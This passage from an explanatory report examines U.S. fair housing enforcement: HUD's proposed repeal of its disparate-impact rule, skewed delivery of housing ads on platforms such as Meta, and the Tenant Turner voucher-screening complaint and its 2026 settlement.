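The status of the screening guidance is less clear. It was gone from HUD's website by February 2025, when HUD also archived the announcement of the guidance. But it isn't on any of HUD's withdrawal lists, including Gibbs's list and *Fair Housing Guidance Memoranda and Documents* (Woll, 2025), which HUD's general counsel drew up in September to disown HUD's 2016 guidance on criminal records.

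A broader HUD memo probably rescinded the screening guidance. In *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates*, written for the landlords' association, Beverly and Howard report that on September 16, 2025, HUD told staff to put all their resources into the strongest cases of intentional discrimination and rescinded any guidance inconsistent with that priority. Much of the screening guidance explains how to prove discrimination without intent. Gibbs also wrote that HUD would keep links to guidance still in effect, so the missing page also suggests that the screening guidance is no longer in effect. HUD seems to have abandoned the document without withdrawing it by name, and a landlord would be unwise to treat it as current policy.

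### HUD's plan to drop the test

Guidance never had the force of law, but the three-step test is in a regulation, which HUD can remove only through a formal process. It proposed to do so on January 14, 2026, saying it would leave questions about discriminatory effect to the courts. On August 10, HUD (2026) added a proposal to remove similar provisions from its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law for programs that receive federal money. Williams (2026) reports in *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency’s Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations* that the January proposal wasn't yet final and that comments on the August addition were open until October 9.

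HUD set out its objections most fully in August, when it argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, citing a 2001 Supreme Court decision. That argument doesn't apply to the Fair Housing Act, because the Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Act allows claims of discriminatory effect.

Another of HUD's objections does apply here. An organization liable for unintended disparities has to investigate its results by race, which costs money, and may then start adjusting its decisions to even out those results, which can itself be unlawful discrimination. A landlord who lowered the cutoff to 650 for group B alone would be doing this. The alternative in the invented example avoids the problem by applying one rent rule to everyone. HUD's objection applies more strongly to the search for fairer models, where a developer picks a model partly because of its results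 by race, even if that model then treats every applicant by the same formula.

Landlords have a more practical complaint. Beverly and Howard wrote that occupancy limits, criminal background checks and policies on rent subsidies could lead to claims against owners who never meant to discriminate. Their association wants clear rules on which convictions count, an end to individual assessments, and less time for applicants to dispute inaccurate information. It had asked HUD to bring back a 2020 version of the regulation that had more safeguards for landlords but that a federal court blocked before it took effect. HUD is instead proposing to have no regulation on the subject. That could leave landlords with less certainty than they asked for, since some appeals courts already use a different framework.

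NFHA and its allies replied on February 13 in *Comments on HUD’s Implementation of the Fair Housing Act’s Disparate Impact Standard* (2026). The executive order behind the proposal claims that discriminatory-effect liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination". NFHA answered that the complainant has to prove the effect first, and that a landlord with a good enough reason can keep the policy unless someone proves a better one exists. NFHA is right about the regulation but doesn't address what a landlord spends on lawyers and statisticians before winning.

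NFHA's stronger argument is that HUD isn't really deferring to the courts, since they can already interpret the Act with the regulation in place. The proposal would take the standard away from HUD's own investigators and administrative judges. HUD Secretary Scott Turner has said the proposal would end the agency's use of the theory, yet under the Act, HUD "shall" investigate every complaint it receives. The letter also cites a *New York Times* report from September 2025 that HUD had cut its fair housing lawyers from 22 to six and brought four discrimination charges that year, compared with an average of 35 in earlier years.

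Outsiders are also losing access to data that would help them check for discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance asked HUD and the Justice Department for complaint data for its 2026 trends report, and both refused for the first time since the series began in 1996. NFHA could reconstruct the Justice Department's figures from a public website, but its 2025 total leaves out complaints handled by HUD and the state and local agencies that HUD funds. HUD and those agencies handled almost 8,500 complaints in 2024.

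NFHA has also tried to measure opposition to the proposal. In *At-Risk Communities & the Proposed HUD Rule*, Mugge-Durum, Lam and Akinwumi (2026) used four large language models to classify 592 available public comments by position. NFHA reports that a "significant majority" opposed the repeal, often mentioning harm to low-income renters, communities of color and people with disabilities. NFHA counted 1,426 comments, according to Davis Vanguard's *HUD Faces Backlash over Plan to Repeal Key Anti-Discrimination Regulation* (2026), so the sample is about 42 percent of them. People who comment on federal rules are not a cross-section of the public, and NFHA had been campaigning against this proposal. The analysis is decent evidence that the commenters disliked the proposal, but it has no bearing on whether the proposal is lawful.

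### What a repeal would leave in place

HUD can't repeal the Fair Housing Act or overrule the Supreme Court, and its January proposal acknowledged the *Inclusive Communities* ruling. *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that courts would keep deciding disparate impact claims, but without a regulation to guide them. An applicant could still sue within two years of a refusal.

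States can also enforce their own laws. Beverly and Howard reminded landlords that HUD's changes don't affect private lawsuits or state and local enforcement. Fourteen attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections, and their guidance covers housing. The California Civil Rights Department's *Comment Regarding Proposed Rule* (2026) opposed the repeal. But NFHA objects to a HUD policy that bars the state agencies and local groups HUD funds from processing discriminatory-effect complaints.

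The free complaint to HUD would probably not help the woman with the 680 score. Someone else has already rented the apartment, and to pursue her case she would need a lawyer willing to gather approval rates by race, get the screening company's records through the court, and pay an expert to find a better rule.

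## Advertising and booking software that exclude renters before they apply

Some renters never get to apply for an apartment because a social media platform doesn't show them the ad or a listing site refuses to book them a viewing. Since nobody has bought a report on them, they don't get the notice that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires after a refusal based on one. Renters who never saw the ad usually can't know they had anything to complain about.

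### Targeting and delivery

When a landlord advertises an apartment on a social media platform, ad targeting is the landlord's choice of audience, such as every adult within 15 miles. Ad delivery is the platform's automated choice of which people in that audience see the ad.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a landlord offers $1 per click for an ad whose audience is half group A and half group B. Whenever someone in the audience opens the platform, his ad competes with others in an instant auction. The platform values the ad at his offer multiplied by the chance that this person will click. If it predicts a 3 percent chance for people in group A and 2 percent for people in group B, the ad is worth 3 cents when shown to group A and 2 cents when shown to group B. If the competing ads are worth 2.5 cents, his ad wins every auction for group A and loses every auction for group B,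 so a small difference in predicted clicks produces a completely one-sided audience. Real auctions also weigh other factors, such as the quality of the ad.

The platform can do this without data on anyone's race, because it can predict clicks from past behavior. Removing race from the targeting menu wouldn't help, because the menu controls who is eligible to see the ad, and this landlord had already made everyone eligible.

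HUD (2024) described the same problem in its guidance on digital housing ads. It gave the example of a mortgage lender that targets a whole metropolitan area to avoid neglecting minority neighborhoods. The platform may still show the ad only in wealthier, Whiter neighborhoods, where it predicts more interest. HUD cited research in which platforms showed an ad picturing a White family more often to White users and one picturing a Black family more often to Black users, partly because of what people tend to click on. Women are also often more expensive to reach than men, so an advertiser looking for cheap views may end up advertising mostly to men.

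### What HUD asked of advertisers and platforms

The guidance covered rentals, sales, mortgages and home insurance, and it treated both advertisers and platforms as potentially liable. HUD withdrew it in September 2025.

The National Fair Housing Alliance warned that platforms shouldn't offer menus of user categories that let landlords pick an audience by a protected characteristic or a close proxy, such as language spoken, census block, or purchases of diapers and cribs. Good intentions are not a legal defense, so a landlord who hides an ad from parents because the building has a pool may be breaking the law.

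Many platforms also let advertisers upload a list of people and ask for others like them. In HUD's example, a property manager uploads a list of current tenants, most of them White and childless. The platform looks for people with similar online behavior and may find more White, childless people, even though the manager didn't ask for either trait.

An ad can also reach everyone and still discourage some people from applying. HUD described a company that advertises the same property with the warnings "no criminal records!" and "good credit only!" in mostly Black neighborhoods, but without them in White neighborhoods. Some Black renters would then rule themselves out before any software screened their records.

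HUD told advertisers to label housing ads correctly, check who is on any list they upload, ask how the platform prevents skewed delivery, and monitor the results where possible. It asked much more of platforms, telling them to handle housing ads in a separate system, look for less discriminatory algorithms, and check that their predictions are about equally accurate for different groups. It also told them not to charge extra for reaching a balanced audience. HUD suggested that platforms test their systems by running two ads for equivalent homes at the same time and comparing who sees them.

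Lawyers who advise the industry objected in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. They called it unrealistic to apply the discriminatory-effect standard to marketing models, which have less information about a person than a screening company has about an applicant. They also thought HUD was implying that housing providers must ensure that all protected groups see their ads equally, which might be impossible to achieve or even test. Their complaint is fair for a landlord with six apartments, who can't see how the ad auction works. It is less convincing for a large platform, since Meta, Facebook's owner, was already measuring and adjusting the delivery of its housing ads under a court settlement.

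NFHA responded only briefly to the guidance. In her July 2024 testimony, Rice emphasized HUD's point that targeting and delivery methods may be acceptable for other products but can break the law when used for housing. She called for ongoing audits of advertising systems but didn't say how closely an ad's audience should match the people eligible to see it.

### Two settlements with the same company

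NFHA and other civil rights groups challenged Facebook's ad system in 2016 and 2018, after journalists found that advertisers could exclude people by personal characteristics. According to Rice, advertisers could exclude African American, Hispanic and Asian American audiences but had no option to exclude White ones. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to change its platform so that advertisers of housing, jobs and credit couldn't discriminate in this way.

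That settlement changed targeting. The landlord in the invented example could comply with it fully and still reach only group A.

In June 2022, the Justice Department filed a complaint alleging that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who would receive housing ads. The court approved a settlement within a week. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms* case page, Meta stopped offering its "Special Ad Audience" tool for housing ads and built a Variance Reduction System. The system is meant to make the people who see a housing ad more closely match the eligible audience in sex and estimated race or ethnicity. The Justice Department said the system would operate on all housing ads across Meta's platforms, with targets that Meta had to meet in stages.

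The variance is roughly the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the two audiences to match. If the eligible audience is split 50–50 and the actual audience 65–35, the variance is 15 percent. The consulting firm Guidehouse independently reviewed Meta's results and verified that the company met its targets from May to August 2024. Figures in an earlier Guidehouse report indicate that about 81 percent of the ads measured had a variance of 10 percent or less by estimated race or ethnicity, and about 59 percent had a variance of 5 percent or less, so delivery was still noticeably uneven for a large minority of ads even with Meta in compliance.

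The targets applied only to ads with at least 300 views, so they could miss a small landlord's ad. They also took the eligible audience as given, so if the landlord's targeting had excluded group B from the start, the platform could still score a variance of zero by matching the audience that remained. Fair advertising therefore needs limits on both targeting and delivery.

The limits on delivery may have expired. In a letter to the court, the Justice Department gave June 27, 2026 as the end of the settlement's extended term. Unless the parties extended it again, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system or report its results. Renters can still sue under the Fair Housing Act. In 2023, a federal appeals court revived a Latino plaintiff's claim that Facebook's targeting methods had discriminated during a housing search. NFHA had filed a supporting brief in the case.

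### Tenant Turner's voucher setting

Tenant Turner, a Virginia company, makes software that lets property managers list rentals and book viewings automatically. A prospective tenant answers some questions, and the software scores the answers from 1 to 10. Anyone with at least a 6 can schedule a viewing. The property manager picks the questions from Tenant Turner's list, which used to include whether to accept leads from people with government vouchers.

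In May 2024, NFHA and two Pennsylvania groups, the Fair Housing Rights Center and the Housing Equality Center, filed an administrative complaint with HUD about that setting. Rice incorrectly called it a lawsuit in her testimony. According to the *Housing Discrimination Complaint*, when a property manager turned vouchers off, the listing stated that the property was "not available for tenants with" a voucher, and the software blocked voucher holders from booking viewings, even in cities where local law prohibits landlords from rejecting them. The company meanwhile advertised its product as a way to comply with the Fair Housing Act.

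NFHA called this fixed rule an algorithm in its press release. The rule fits NFHA's broad definition of AI, but the case provides no evidence about models trained on data.

The investigation began in 2019 with a listing in Washington, D.C., where the law protects voucher holders. NFHA created two profiles, one with a voucher and one without, and requested a viewing with each. The profile with a voucher got a screen that began with "Sorry" and listed the property's restrictions, while the other got confirmation that the request had gone to the property manager. NFHA saw the same difference in Charlotte on December 21, 2021, when two testers asked about the same home.

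From late 2021, testers for the three groups made more than 50 attempts to book viewings in a dozen places, including Memphis and Philadelphia. Forty-five testers with vouchers couldn't schedule a viewing, and 44 of them saw the "Sorry" screen. Meeting the listed minimum income didn't help. In Philadelphia, all twelve attempts in one round of testing failed.

NFHA also counted the listings on the site that excluded voucher holders. It found more than 440 on a single day in the summer of 2022 and over 4,005 in five rounds of data collection between August 2022 and March 2023, though a home that stayed on the market might have been counted more than once. The complaint says that such listings appeared in 54 localities with laws protecting voucher holders. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA and Fellow Fair Housing Advocates File Complaint* (2024), the press release from the day of filing,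 says 23 localities. It is therefore unclear how many of the listings broke a local law.

Tenant Turner had faced the same accusation in Massachusetts. In April 2022 it settled with the state's attorney general and agreed to stop offering features there that identified or automatically disqualified voucher holders. The National Fair Housing Alliance argued that the company therefore knew about the problem but continued the practice in other states. Memphis and Philadelphia listings that excluded voucher holders were still on the site in January 2024.

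### From vouchers to race

Federal fair housing law doesn't protect voucher holders as such, so the complaint alleged race discrimination. It relied on who has vouchers.

| Place | Black share of voucher households | Black share of renters | White share of voucher households | White share of renters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 83.5% | 44% | 9% | 39% |
| Memphis | 96% | 69% | 1% | 21% |
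| United States | 48% | 20% | 30% | 52% |

On these figures, a Black renter household is about eight times as likely as a White one to have a voucher in Philadelphia, 29 times in Memphis and four times nationally. The complaint gives a "disparity ratio" of 96 for Memphis, which overstates the difference because it doesn't adjust for the city having more Black renters than White ones.

Only about 7 percent of Black renter households in Memphis have vouchers, so a ban on vouchers still leaves about 93 percent of them eligible, compared with nearly all White renter households. A company could argue that this gap is far smaller than the one in the earlier invented example, where a credit cutoff accepted group B at half the rate of group A. NFHA could answer that almost everyone the ban excludes is Black. NFHA's argument seems stronger, since the ban affects only the people it excludes, but HUD's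 three-step test sets no ratio, so a court might not agree.

The complaint also says that "Section 8", the older name for the voucher program, often serves as a proxy for Black households. That may describe how some landlords think, but the statistical relationship runs in only one direction, because nearly every voucher household in Memphis is Black while most Black renters have no voucher. The evidence better fits a claim of discriminatory effect.

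A landlord could still defend the refusal by citing a reason such as the voucher program's inspections and paperwork. That defense would be difficult in Philadelphia, where refusing vouchers is itself illegal, and stronger where no local law forbids it. NFHA also alleged that the listings were discriminatory statements. HUD notes that courts judge such statements by what an ordinary reader would understand, whatever the advertiser intended. These listings mentioned vouchers but not race, so that part of the complaint looks weaker.

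Responsibility was easier to trace than in many disputes over screening scores. The property manager chose to exclude voucher holders, but Tenant Turner wrote the question, supplied the wording and blocked the booking.

### The agreement of July 2026

The parties settled, so HUD never had to decide any of this. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Organizations and Tenant Turner Reach Agreement* (2026), announced on July 1, says that Tenant Turner had already removed the functions that could identify voucher holders or stop them from booking their own tours. The company agreed to pay the three groups $85,000, adopt an equal opportunity policy, train its staff, and make new advertisers certify that they comply with fair housing law. The announcement mentions no payment to renters and no outside testing to check that the changes last.

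Tenant Turner admitted no wrongdoing. It said that voucher holders could always contact landlords directly to arrange a tour, and its chief executive, Vanessa Anderson, said the company didn't believe landlords had used the platform to discriminate. The option of contacting landlords directly may have limited the harm, but people without vouchers could still book online in a few minutes, while voucher holders saw a screen that listed the property as unavailable.

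The agreement also can't make landlords accept vouchers. Over three years of testing by the Housing Equality Center, Philadelphia housing providers told prospective tenants 68 percent of the time that they didn't take vouchers, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance. Some voucher holders will now be able to book a tour, only to be refused in person. The change still removes a tool that applied the refusal automatically, but it may also make refusals harder to count, because a refusal spoken at a viewing doesn't appear in a listing.

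### What testing adds to a comment letter

In its 2023 comment to the FTC and the CFPB, NFHA argued from other people's research that screening harms certain groups. Paired testing can show what a particular product does to a particular renter, which a comment of that kind can't. If two people ask about the same home on the same day and differ mainly in how they will pay, different answers are good evidence that the payment method caused the difference.

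In most of the Tenant Turner tests, the tester with a voucher seems not to have been paired with a tester who didn't have one. The tests were still persuasive when the screen listed the voucher as a reason. But in September 2023, two Philadelphia testers got a vaguer message saying that they couldn't book automatically because of "one or more of this property's rental requirements". Income or a pet could also explain that result, so a test that produces such a message also needs a tester without a voucher.

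The tests provide little evidence of how common voucher bans are, because the groups chose listings that already displayed one. They also can't show how many real voucher holders lost a home. A learned model would be harder to test, because a single pair may differ in some detail that affects the model's output, so finding a pattern would take many pairs. For an equivalent test of ad delivery, HUD suggests running matched ads and comparing their audiences.

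HUD helped pay for this investigation through a grant. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Request for Information on AI Risks and Modernization in Financial Services* (2026), its August comment to Maxine Waters, cites the Facebook and Tenant Turner settlements as evidence that private groups can fill gaps left by regulators. It adds that individuals will struggle to detect complex discrimination on their own and that the groups need stable funding. The Tenant Turner case supports this argument well, because a rejected voucher holder would have seen only one "Sorry" screen, and organized testing was needed to show that the same thing was happening in a dozen places.

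### Rents that rise above what a voucher covers

A voucher holder who gets past the ad and the booking page may still find that the rent has changed. Rice told Congress that rent-setting software can change prices daily or weekly, and that rents may rise above the fair market rents HUD sets for the voucher program. If the program would support $1,500 and the software raises the rent from $1,480 to $1,530 before she applies, she may lose the apartment even though no one rejected her. This is plausible, but Rice gave no figures on how often it happens. In September 2026, NFHA and The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights led 27 organizations in asking the FTC to ban "surveillance pricing" outright, according to Smith (2026), in *National Fair Housing Alliance and The Leadership Conference Lead Coalition*. They were responding to the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement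 Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). The FTC says it has no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances. It defines personalized pricing as using personal data to set a price based on what a company believes an individual will spend. Under that definition, a ban would cover a landlord who used an applicant's data to set her rent, but not software that raises the rent for everyone, which is the problem Rice described. Smith's summary of the coalition's comment doesn't mention rents.
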